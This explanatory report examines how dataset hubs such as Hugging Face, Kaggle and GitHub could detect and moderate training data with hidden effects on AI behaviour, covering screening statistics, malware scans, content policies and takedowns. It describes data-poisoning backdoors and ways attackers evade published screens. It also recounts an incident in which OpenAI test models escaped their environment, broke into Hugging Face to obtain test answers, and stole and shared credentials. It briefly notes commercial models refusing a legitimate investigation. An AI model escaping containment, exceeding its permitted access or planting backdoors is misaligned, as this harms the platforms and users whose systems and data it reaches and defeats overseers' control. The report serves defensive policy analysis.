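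Reading a sample of the rows is not a reliable check either. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If 250 rows in a million-row dataset were poisoned, a random sample of 200 rows would have only a 5% chance of including even one. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, and some poisoned data got past all of them. They recommend auditing the trained model as well.

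### How many alarms would be false

The usefulness of a screen depends heavily on how rare the harmful datasets are. Nobody knows the real number, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose that a hub has a million datasets, of which 100 are poisoned, and that its screen detects 62.5% of them, as Cho and colleagues' did. It would raise about 62 true alarms and miss the other 38. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate:

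| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 62 | 220,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 62 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 62 | 100 | 38% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, which would be good for most tests, the screen would flag about 160 datasets for every poisoned one. A hub that automatically removed every flagged dataset would punish thousands of innocent uploaders to stop 62 bad datasets. At a rate of 0.01%, the list would be short enough for staff to investigate, though most of the flagged datasets would still be false alarms.

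Cho and colleagues found no false alarms in 12 trials, which is too few to establish which row of the table applies. By the usual 95% standard, their result is compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 22%, because even at that rate the chance that 12 harmless datasets would all pass is 0.78¹², or about 5%. A hub would need to screen around 300 harmless datasets without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 1%, and around 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01%.

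Some evidence also suggests that the false-positive rate is not tiny. Cho and colleagues set the threshold so that clean data should cross it less than 0.5% of the time. This assumes that neutral datasets score zero on average, but their 12 neutral datasets averaged about 1.2. A rough bell-curve fit to those scores suggests that about 2% of similar datasets would cross the threshold. The neutral datasets were also all creative writing from three models, whereas a hub holds many kinds of data, from legal questions to computer code.

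Checking for more kinds of harm produces more false alarms. Even if the false alarm rate really were 0.5% for each suspected sentence, a hub that checked every dataset for 20 unrelated prejudices would wrongly flag nearly 10% of the harmless ones. If the forecasting method's errors fell evenly on harmful and harmless cases, it would wrongly flag about 30% of harmless datasets, or 300,000 out of a million, for a single type of failure.

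### Test-training a small model

A hub could also fine-tune a small model on the dataset and check whether its behaviour changes, as Ye and colleagues did to build their collection. Test-training has an advantage over the other methods because the hub observes a change in behaviour instead of inferring one from the rows. If the hub finds a problem, it can show the uploader the model's answers.

The hub would still have to decide which questions to ask. Ye and colleagues checked most of their trained models only for the behaviour they were looking for, because running every set of questions on every model was too expensive. The hub's questions would also be unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

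Screening results also depend on which model is tested. Cho and colleagues scored models' prejudice using multiple-choice questions. Stories from a Llama teacher raised the scores of Llama students by 21.6 points on average. Data from a Llama teacher raised Mistral's score by only 6.6 points and lowered OLMo's by 2.7. A hub that tested only on OLMo could have cleared data that made Llama models much more prejudiced. Testing on several popular model families would reduce this risk, at several times the cost.

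Nobody has measured how often test-training would wrongly flag the ordinary datasets on a hub.

### Screening everything or only popular datasets

The measurements above allow a rough comparison of a hub's options, again assuming 100 poisoned datasets in a million, spread evenly between popular and obscure ones, and a 1% false-positive rate for every check. Screening detects 62.5% of poisoned datasets and takes 7.5 minutes on one chip. Test-training detects 66% and takes 42 minutes. The 66% is the share of datasets from Ye and colleagues' second release that passed their rule again on retraining. Both times are Wang and colleagues' figures for Qwen.

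| Policy | Poisoned datasets caught | False alarms | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everything | 62 | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| Test-train on everything | 66 | 10,000 | 700,000 |
| Screen everything, then test-train on what it flags | 41 | 100 | 132,000 |
| Screen the 15,000 most popular | 1 | 150 | 1,900 |
| Test-train on the 15,000 most popular | 1 | 150 | 10,500 |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, even test-training on everything would cost about $1.4 million. The full cost would be higher because it would include repeat runs, very large datasets and questioning each model, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the price Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face. New uploads would add little. Even if all of the roughly 6,500 repositories users add each day were datasets, screening them for one behaviour would take about 34 chips running continuously.

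Combining the two checks cuts false alarms from 10,000 to 100 while keeping about two thirds of the true alarms, which makes it by far the best way to screen a whole hub. However, if the same harmless datasets tend to trigger both checks, far more than 100 false alarms would remain.

Checking only the popular datasets would catch very few of the poisoned ones, but it could still do a lot to protect users. If dataset downloads are as concentrated as model downloads, the average dataset in the top 15,000 gets about 8,000 times as many downloads as the average dataset outside it. The one or two poisoned datasets in the top 15,000 would then account for over 99% of all downloads of poisoned data.

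A short list also allows more careful work. A hub could test each of the 15,000 datasets twice on three model families for about 63,000 chip-hours, or $126,000 at the same assumed price. It could then have specialists investigate the results, which it could never do for a million datasets. Letting users request a check of an obscure dataset before training on it would give some protection against targeted attacks.

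A determined attacker could sometimes beat any of these arrangements. None of the detection rates in the table comes from a test against an attacker trying to evade that check, and Cho and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt. If a hub published its screen, an attacker could run it privately and keep changing the dataset until it passed. Ye and colleagues' search worked in much this way, favouring datasets whose effects an AI judge could not guess. A hub could make evasion harder by keeping some of its test questions secret and changing its test models from time to time.

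The platform would also have to repeat the check whenever the files change. Otherwise an uploader could pass with clean data, wait for the dataset to become popular, and then add poisoned rows.

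## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and malware scanning

Scanning for malicious code is much more mature than screening for hidden effects on AI behaviour. Hugging Face scans every file that users upload to the Hub, its hosting site, and outside researchers have searched the whole site for particular dangers. Scanners still miss some attacks, and in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code inside the company's own systems.

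### A dataset that attacked the hub

Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that people upload, for example to show the first rows on a dataset's page. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and used them to reach several of the company's internal systems.

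The intruder was an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research prototype could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models escaped from the test environment to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to the prototype.

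Hugging Face's first notice described two ways in which the dataset ran code. According to the summary of its detailed timeline of 27 July, only one of them ran code (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The other made the server reveal the contents of its own files, including credentials. Both exploited the same loading program, which follows settings that the uploader supplies.

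The files that caused the leak were valid and used a documented feature of the HDF5 format, according to *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* by the HDF Group, which maintains the format. An ordinary virus scanner would have had little reason to flag them.

The known damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets apparently linked to the test, although it also read some search query records. The agent gained permission to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved, though OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

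Users were lucky that the agent was looking for test answers. An intruder who wanted to poison popular datasets might have tried to use the same access to change them, and trainers would have had no reason to distrust datasets they already knew. A hub's duty to protect users from bad datasets therefore includes preventing intruders from tampering with the ones it already hosts.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened controls on what could run on its systems and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. According to noze, security tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was happening, but the company had not connected them in time. Hugging Face told the public three days after the agent's last recorded action and advised users to replace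 their access tokens, which is a reasonable standard for other hubs to meet.

The breach also matters for plans to screen datasets, because a hub has to open a dataset to screen it. Test-training a model means running even more software on a stranger's files. A hub should do this work on isolated machines that hold no valuable credentials.

If a hub relies on another company's AI model for screening, the model might also refuse to examine the datasets the hub most needs to check. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines instead.

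### The end of loading scripts

Uploaders could once include a loading script, a small program that prepared the data on the user's computer. Hugging Face's "datasets" library, which many people use to load data from the Hub, ran this script automatically at first. Later versions ran it only with the user's permission. A malicious uploader could use the script to run almost any code on the user's computer.

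Hugging Face removed support for these scripts in version 4.0.0 of the library, released in July 2025. According to the release notes on NewReleases, the setting that let users permit them no longer works. The company had already turned off the dataset viewer for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it, according to a post in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. The company advised uploaders to remove the script and store the data in a plain format such as CSV.

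Removing dataset scripts broke some older projects. In another thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user asked how to load data that needed a script, and the suggested workaround was to install an older version of the library, which also brings back the risk. Removing scripts was still a good decision, because it protected everyone who updated without Hugging Face having to work out which uploaders were malicious.

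Datasets could still be harmful to open afterwards. The July 2026 breach came a year later and depended on settings and file features instead of a loading script. NVD's *CVE-2026-66007 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes another weakness in the library that could expose a user's private files.

A hub can't deal with hidden effects in the same way. Few trainers need an uploader's script if the data comes in a standard format, but all of them need the rows, which cause the hidden effects.

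### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face combines its own checks with those of several security companies:

| Check | What it looks for | Does it cover datasets? |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an antivirus program | Malware in any file | Yes |
| Pickle scan | Suspicious commands in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened | Only datasets that contain such files |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and access keys | Yes |
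| VirusTotal | Malware, using a large threat database | Yes |
| Protect AI | Dangerous code in pickle, Keras and similar formats | It scans public repositories, but mainly for threats found in models |
| JFrog | Malicious code in model files | No |

Hugging Face runs ClamAV every time someone changes a repository and warns users about unsafe files, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV that covers every public file. In October 2025, VirusTotal added its own results, which users can see before downloading a model or dataset (VirusTotal, 2025). Other hubs may do less. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for models that users upload to Kaggle.

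The checks can miss malicious files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes that scan as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. In September 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that it had uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository and no scanner had detected it.

A warning also does little if people don't see it. In 2024, Protect AI found that the Hub showed flags on its web pages but gave no warning to people who loaded a flagged model or dataset through code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. Some of those models may never have been run, and some may not be malicious, but the result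 is still a good reason to put warnings in the download software as well as on the web page. The same would apply to warnings about hidden effects, since a company's automated training system downloads a dataset without opening its page.

### Passwords in 6,003 datasets

Truffle Security has shown that it is possible to check every public dataset on the Hub for a well-defined problem. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) reports that the security company searched 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

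Truffle Security made the count itself and sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from showing that the problem is large. But its method has a great advantage over any screen for hidden effects, because the software can test whether a suspected password still works by trying it with the service that issued it. This removes most false alarms before a person has to look at them.

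Leaked credentials can also lead to poisoned data. Ayrey counted 237 Hugging Face tokens that let someone change files on the Hub. A thief could use one to add bad rows to a dataset people already trust. During the July breach, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Many credentials were still there even though Hugging Face already uses TruffleHog, Truffle Security's own scanner. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog partners with Hugging Face to scan for secrets* explains that the automatic check runs on new and changed files, so it may never have examined older files. When it finds a working credential, it emails the uploader, who can turn those emails off, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*.

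The uploader may also be the wrong person to notify. Someone pasted a Brazilian lending company's access key into a chatbot, and the conversation was included in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Ayrey found about 18 copies of the key. The people who uploaded those copies could delete the row containing the key but couldn't cancel it. Hugging Face could help more by alerting the service that issued the key, which could cancel it and make every copy useless.

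Nobody can cancel a hidden effect that way. If 18 people have copied a harmful dataset, the hub has to find each copy and separately warn the people who use it.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

The security research site Malspark scanned models instead of datasets. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), it went through all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub on 26 November 2026. It examined 572,184 chat templates (the small scripts that prepare a user's message for a model) without running any, and found five malicious models from two accounts. People had downloaded these models 2,428 times.

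Two of the models contained a hidden program that could take control of a Windows computer, and prompted the user to run a command that would start it. The other three were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a harmful script. Antivirus and pickle scanners had not flagged the files, and all five models were still online the day after the scan.

One of the accounts uploaded its two models with clean templates, then changed the templates four days later. Repeat checks are meant to catch this kind of switch.

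Malspark's own count of five covers only one kind of attack, so it is not an estimate of all the malware on the Hub. Protect AI's broader scan of more than four million models found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1.3% of the models. The two figures differ partly because Protect AI counted many kinds of risk, including suspicious features that may be harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

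At a false-positive rate of 1%, Malspark would have wrongly flagged about 33,000 repositories while looking for those five. Malspark could keep its list short because a template containing instructions for an agent to download a script is readable evidence of an attack, which an investigator can confirm in minutes.

### Why these scans miss hidden effects

Malware scanners look for known patterns or code that could run, so they don't detect hidden effects of training data. Ye and colleagues' drink-driving dataset would pass even if all the scanners worked perfectly, because it contains no program for ClamAV to recognise and no password for TruffleHog to test.

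Better virus databases wouldn't solve this. Once researchers identify a malicious file, scanners can search for its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. A hub could use fingerprints to find exact copies of datasets known to cause harm, and this would be well worth doing because it takes little effort. But changing a single character gives the file a new fingerprint. Datasets with quite different rows can also produce the same behaviour, so there may be no shared phrase to search for.

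A clean scan can easily mislead users. VirusTotal's announcement lists data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the threats to AI, but the tools it describes analyse code and file formats. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a repository will "appear back as safe" once its owner removes a suspicious file. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security terms in documentation strongly influenced how safe they felt.

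A hub should therefore label a clean scan result "no malware found" rather than "safe". If nobody has tested how a dataset affects models trained on it, the label should say that too.

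## Hugging Face's content rules

A dataset that passes every malware scan can still break Hugging Face's rules on what people may upload. Those rules let the company remove almost anything, including a dataset that covertly changes a model's behaviour, but readers can't tell from them when it would do so.

### How GPT-4chan led to a content policy

Hugging Face launched the Hub without any public terms of service or content policy. Its first terms, from May 2021, banned "misleading or unlawful" content and allowed the company to remove anything it found concerning, according to Gorwa and Veale. These terms were little help a year later in the hard case of GPT-4chan, a model Kilcher uploaded after using it to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan.

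Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" on the model's discussion page. He was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added more warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it or deploy it with one click. Staff looked for a licence or a form of gating that would limit the model to research, didn't find one, and eventually blocked access altogether. An anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect abuse.

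Hugging Face published a content policy that August with clear rules for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only asked the public for feedback. In June 2023 the company replaced this with a single list of restricted content for everything on the Hub. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as a core value, both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. This focus makes sense for hate speech and fake sexual images, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who trained a model on downloaded recipes and never agreed to it approving of drink-driving.

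### What the current policy forbids

Hugging Face dated its current policy 10 April 2025, and the policy was still online in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from an independent service that archives companies' terms. Among other things, the company restricts:

- content that harms individuals or groups, including hate speech, harassment and terrorist material
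- any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content that someone made without consent or uses to harass
- content that violates someone's privacy or intellectual property
- malicious code and other attacks on computer systems
- abuse of the site, such as spam, cryptomining and rewarding people for likes

The security clause comes closest to covering data poisoning. According to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, it covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as malware, trojans and viruses.

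Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content that isn't on the list "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", under a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. Datasets with hidden effects on AI behaviour surely pose such a challenge, so the clause allows Hugging Face to remove them, but it doesn't oblige the company to look for them or to act on reports.

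Another clause, apparently for users in Australia, requires uploaders to take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This is a useful precedent because it concerns what an upload might later make possible, whatever the files look like. A similar rule for hidden effects in general would be much harder to comply with, since most uploaders have no good way to predict those effects.

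### Whether any clause covers a hidden effect

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a host can consider when it judges a model: what its maker intended, how people are known to have misused it, and what someone could do with it. Hugging Face's rules mostly depend on intent ("designed to") or on harm. Intent is hard to prove when a dataset's rows look ordinary, and the harm appears only later, in a model that someone else trains on the data.

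The datasets described so far would fare very differently under the rules:

| Dataset | Closest rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Network data with a backdoor that lets an intruder through | Content designed to gain unauthorised access | Yes, if the hub can show intent |
| Help-desk answers with a trigger that promotes a fraudulent repair service | Misleading content | Yes, if the uploader knew |
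| Insecure code that makes a model hostile | Content that attempts to generate malicious code | Doubtful, because careless code is not malware |
| Recipes that lead a model to approve of drink-driving | Content that harms individuals or groups | Only if harm by a trained model counts |
| Help-desk answers that never admit ignorance | None | No |

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) prohibits misleading content, and this rule is probably the best existing basis for removing a poisoned dataset. If an uploader plants a backdoor and describes the data as ordinary customer support, the description is misleading whatever the rows look like. Hugging Face could then remove the dataset without deciding whether a backdoor counts as a computer attack. Its 2023 list of restricted content also included "intentionally deceptive" material.

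A rule about deception doesn't apply to an uploader who didn't know the data would change a model's behaviour. To remove such a dataset, Hugging Face would have to interpret "harms" broadly or rely on its general power to remove whatever it likes. If "harms" covered any dataset that might lead a model to say something dangerous, it would also cover DSSE-1, whose target behaviours include encouraging self-harm, and much of the other data that researchers use to study the problem.

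A narrower rule would work better, such as requiring uploaders to disclose on the dataset card any harmful hidden effect they know about. If an uploader didn't know about an effect, Hugging Face could ask them to correct the card once someone produces good evidence of it. Honest uploaders could meet both requirements without being able to predict the result of training.

### Sanctions and appeals

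Hugging Face has options besides leaving a dataset alone or deleting it. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, Hugging Face staff can ask the uploader to change the content, lower its ranking, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, restrict interactions, disable access, or suspend or close the account. Hugging Face's 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also lists asking the owner to gate an upload or make it private.

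The evidence will usually be uncertain, so it helps to have several options. A request to correct the dataset card would be proportionate to one credible report of a mild effect. Disabling access would be easier to justify if several people reproduced a dangerous effect and the uploader ignored them.

Lowering a dataset's ranking is a limited remedy because it makes the dataset less visible in the trending list and in feeds, but a training system could still load it by name. Gorwa and Veale point out that outsiders can't easily tell how often Hugging Face limits visibility, because it doesn't report these decisions publicly by default. If Hugging Face has enough evidence to make a dataset harder to find, it should normally also give the reason on the dataset's page.

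The "Not For All Audiences" tag triggers a pop-up warning that visitors must click through. Hugging Face created it for violent and sexual content. Adding a similar tag for datasets with known training effects would be a small change.

An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email a complaint to the company's legal team, with arguments and evidence. According to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*, users can take unresolved disputes to a certified outside body under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and Hugging Face commits to taking part in good faith.

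To appeal against an accusation that a dataset has a hidden effect, the uploader would have to train models on the data and test them, and a hobbyist may not have the equipment. GitHub faced a similar imbalance in copyright disputes. In 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry, then restored it following a public outcry and legal advice. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such claims. Helping dataset uploaders would be far cheaper. A hub could pay for several repeat runs, with comparison runs on ordinary data, for the price of a lunch, since Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on Qwen took less than an hour on one chip.

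### Reporting a poisoned dataset in public

To report a dataset, a user opens a menu on its page, gives a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and writes a description. This opens a public discussion on the dataset's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, so someone who poisoned a dataset can read any report made this way. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

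Public discussion works well when a dataset changes AI behaviour by accident. Other users learn about the problem, the uploader can respond or fix the data, and someone with enough computing power can try to reproduce the result. Hugging Face also asks uploaders to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports, and an honest uploader may well know what went wrong.

Publicly reporting a deliberate attack has serious drawbacks. The attacker might change the files as soon as the report appears, and the hub would then investigate a clean version unless it checked the file history. If the report includes the backdoor's trigger, any reader can use it to exploit models that people have already trained. Leaving the trigger out avoids that but makes the accusation nearly impossible for other users to check.

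People can also report content privately by emailing Hugging Face's safety team, though the reporting menu doesn't direct them there. The company's head of communications mentioned this option when Transformer, an AI news publication, asked about banned material on the site for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer had found accounts that were still uploading such material and were still active when the article came out. Emailing staff therefore doesn't guarantee quick action, even when a person can see at a glance that the content breaks the rules.

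Someone who finds a live backdoor should save the exact version of the dataset, email the trigger to Hugging Face's safety team, and open a public discussion that warns people without revealing the trigger. Hugging Face could make this much easier by adding a "security problem" option that sends the details to staff and puts only a short notice on the page. It should also set a deadline for dealing with the report, because people may keep training models on the dataset while it investigates.

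### Hosts as points of control

Gorwa and Veale describe hosts as a potential "regulatory access point", a place where one company's decisions affect what many developers can easily use. They want platforms to use that position carefully, fairly and proportionately. The case for using it is strong when datasets have hidden effects, because the host can put a warning where every trainer downloads the data.

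They are much less confident that hosts can do the analysis alone, and say platforms should not "attempt to analyse all the models, for all the harms, all the time". They suggest bringing in outside expertise, for instance from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a platform has reason to take seriously. They also propose evidence packs, standard forms listing what a person must provide to show that a model is harmful or has been misused.

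Gorwa and Veale wrote about models, but evidence packs may suit datasets even better. A moderator can test a suspicious model directly, but somebody has to train a model on a suspicious dataset before there is anything to test. The person complaining has often done this already, and a form could ask for the details that the hub needs to repeat the training. Hugging Face's current form has a single box for the description, and many reporters won't think to include those details.

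Strict rules can push people to other sites, which limits what a host can do about determined attackers and their willing customers. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, a file-sharing network for AI models whose makers designed it to resist moderation, and people quickly put Meta's first LLaMA model on BitTorrent after Meta had limited it to researchers. This limit matters much less for hidden effects, because the people at risk are trainers who don't want the effect and have no reason to move to another site to get a poisoned dataset.

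### GitHub's exception for security research

GitHub faced a similar dispute over software in 2021, when it removed a researcher's demonstration code for attacking four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but Microsoft had issued a fix, and security researchers normally publish such code once a fix exists. Many researchers were furious about the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub.

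GitHub then proposed new rules and asked for comments in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), which distinguishes harmful content in active use from research code that is merely stored on the site. After a month of discussion, the company changed the draft to explicitly permit dual-use research, which both attackers and defenders can use (*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021).

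Under its current rules, GitHub assumes that people who post such research mean well. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a copy, usually by making people log in to see it, and it removes the copy fully only as a last resort. GitHub tries to contact the owner, keeps restrictions temporary where it can and offers an appeal. It also recommends that researchers describe any dangerous content in a disclaimer and give a contact address for complaints.

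Most of this would transfer well to research datasets. The main difference is that software flaws usually get fixed, so researchers can wait for the fix before publishing. No update will stop models from learning unwanted behaviour from data, so requiring researchers to wait for one would prevent publication indefinitely.

GitHub has stricter rules for npm, its JavaScript package registry, than for its code repositories, because people mainly use npm to install and run code, not to study it. A dataset hub serves both purposes. A researcher might download a poisoned dataset to test a detector, and an automated training system might fetch the same files without anyone looking at them. Hugging Face should separate the two uses. It could allow harmful research data in a clearly marked, gated form and apply stricter rules to datasets that anyone can load with a single line of code.

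GitHub's rules on AI tools are narrower. They ban projects that promote the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. They don't cover datasets that covertly change a model's behaviour, but GitHub's practice of judging projects in context would also work well for suspicious datasets. GitHub looks at how the owner configures and markets a project, and what the documentation contains and links to.

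### A bad stroke dataset on Kaggle

A recent case on Kaggle involved a much more obviously bad dataset, a collection of face images that researchers had used to train systems to recognise strokes. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that two critics, Barnett and Gibson, ran reverse image searches and found that many of the pictures showed Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Others showed children, infants and celebrities. A paper that used the collection had proposed detecting strokes in real time to speed up treatment.

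Barnett told Kaggle that the stroke dataset was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it up. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle removed it months later, for copyright infringement. Kaggle gave the uploader its reasons and instructions for an appeal. Everyone else got a "page not found" error with no explanation, and Kaggle didn't answer a question about how it informs a dataset's users.

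A host would understandably rather enforce copyright than judge science, because ownership has fairly clear rules and removing every poor dataset would be a lot of work. But the people who had trained medical models on these images needed to know that the labels were wrong, and they couldn't learn that from a copyright takedown. If Kaggle would not act on a flaw that anyone could confirm with an image search, it probably would not act on a complaint about a hidden effect either. Posting the criticism on the dataset's page would have helped users more than the eventual takedown did, and Kaggle wouldn't have needed to decide whether the criticism was right.

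### A small collection at the University of Florida

The University of Florida is much more selective. Its computing centre keeps a shared collection of AI datasets for users of its supercomputer, HiPerGator. Researchers request a dataset, and staff add it if it complies with the centre's hosting policy, according to UF Research Computing's *AI Reference Datasets*. When a dataset has conditions beyond its licence, the centre puts them in a separate file alongside the data. For example, users of Mozilla's Common Voice recordings must agree not to try to identify the speakers. People report problems through a support ticket, and staff investigate and remove the dataset if necessary.

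Hugging Face receives far too many uploads to approve datasets by hand, but it could adopt a standard, separate file that lists a dataset's known training effects. Anyone who downloads the data would also get this file, whereas a warning on the web page isn't included in the download. Universities and companies could also keep small collections of dataset versions they have tested, so that their staff don't have to choose from a million uploads.

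### Research data that is harmful by design

Researchers who work on misaligned models need datasets that cause misalignment. Nobody could measure whether a screen works without them. Cho and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on deliberately prejudiced data. If a hub removed such data, defenders would have fewer tests, but attackers would barely be inconvenienced because they could generate more with an automated search like the one by Ye and colleagues.

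The more realistic danger is that someone collecting every question-and-answer dataset on the Hub for a large training run might accidentally include a few that researchers built to make models hostile. Researchers can prevent this in several ways, and some already use these methods for misalignment data.

Gating, which requires people to enter contact details before they can access a dataset, is the simplest measure. Gorwa and Veale suggest that on Hugging Face it may amount to "friction theatre", because the company doesn't verify those details. That is a fair criticism of gating as a defence against criminals. It applies less to research data, where a gate mainly has to stop automated collectors and careless people, and neither will fill in a form with a false name.

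A researcher can also put the data in a password-protected archive and publish the password beside it. Anyone can then open the file, but web scrapers can't read the contents unless somebody deliberately unlocks it. The hub's viewer and scanners can't read them either, so attackers could use the same method to avoid checks. A hub should therefore ask for an unlocked copy or at least a full description.

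The third method is a marker string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. The researcher puts it in the file so that developers who want to avoid such data can search for it and exclude anything that contains it. Adding it takes almost no effort, and it still works on copies at other sites. But it only works if developers search for it, and it is lost if someone copies the rows without it, so putting it in every row is safer than only at the top. It also won't appear in text that a misaligned model generates after training on the data, even though that text may pass on the misalignment.

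People who download DSSE-1 get some warning from its name, which describes the collection as "datasets with surprising side effects". They would lose that warning if someone re-uploaded one of its cookery datasets as "everyday recipes". Hugging Face could find exact copies by their fingerprints and ask the new uploader to restore the original description. If the uploader refused, removing the copy would be reasonable, since defenders would still have the labelled original.

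### Why "changes behaviour" cannot be the test

Banning every dataset that changes a model's behaviour would rule out fine-tuning data in general, because changing behaviour is the purpose of fine-tuning. People also disagree about which changes are harmful. In February 2025, for instance, someone complained about a dataset that strips Chinese censorship from models. A model that used to refuse questions about the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square might answer them after training on such data. Many users would see that as a fix, though Chinese officials might well call it harmful.

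In a similar dispute in 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let people generate audio of Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited a licence condition in the underlying software that prohibited "religious and political activities". According to Gorwa and Veale, the published takedown request was partly redacted, and no request was published for a related project named after Winnie the Pooh. In 2021, a Beijing industry body had asked GitHub to remove similar software, and GitHub appears to have refused to remove it worldwide.

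A vague rule against changing behaviour would make such requests much easier to win. The person complaining would only need to show that the dataset changed a model's answers, which nearly every useful dataset does. Hosts would then have to decide which political answers a model should give, under the most pressure from whoever complained most.

Disclosure is a better starting point because a host can require it without taking sides. If the dataset card explains that the data removes censorship, trainers can decide for themselves whether to use it. If a recipe dataset quietly makes a model praise the Chinese government, the host should treat it the same way as one that makes a model attack that government. In either case, the host should ask the uploader to disclose the effect on the card, and remove the dataset if the uploader planted the effect and hid it.

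Some datasets would deserve removal or strict gating even if described honestly, such as one promoted as a way to make a companion chatbot encourage self-harm. Hugging Face's existing rules against harmful content can deal with these, because the uploader has stated the purpose openly.

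## LAION-5B and the limits of takedown

Removing a dataset from a hub stops new downloads there, but doesn't affect existing copies, datasets built from it or models trained on it. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, an image collection that its makers withdrew in December 2023 because some of its links led to child sexual abuse material. They acted within about a day of hearing of the problem, but a model trained on the collection was still on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

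### How researchers found the links

LAION, a non-profit research group, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each of its 5.85 billion entries gave the web address of an image, a caption and a few automatically generated estimates, such as how likely the image was to be explicit. The dataset contained no images, so users who wanted to train a model ran a program that downloaded them from the original websites.

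David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching LAION-5B in September 2023. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious content and couldn't get anyone to act on it. Thiel started with the entries that LAION's software rated most likely to be explicit. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches.

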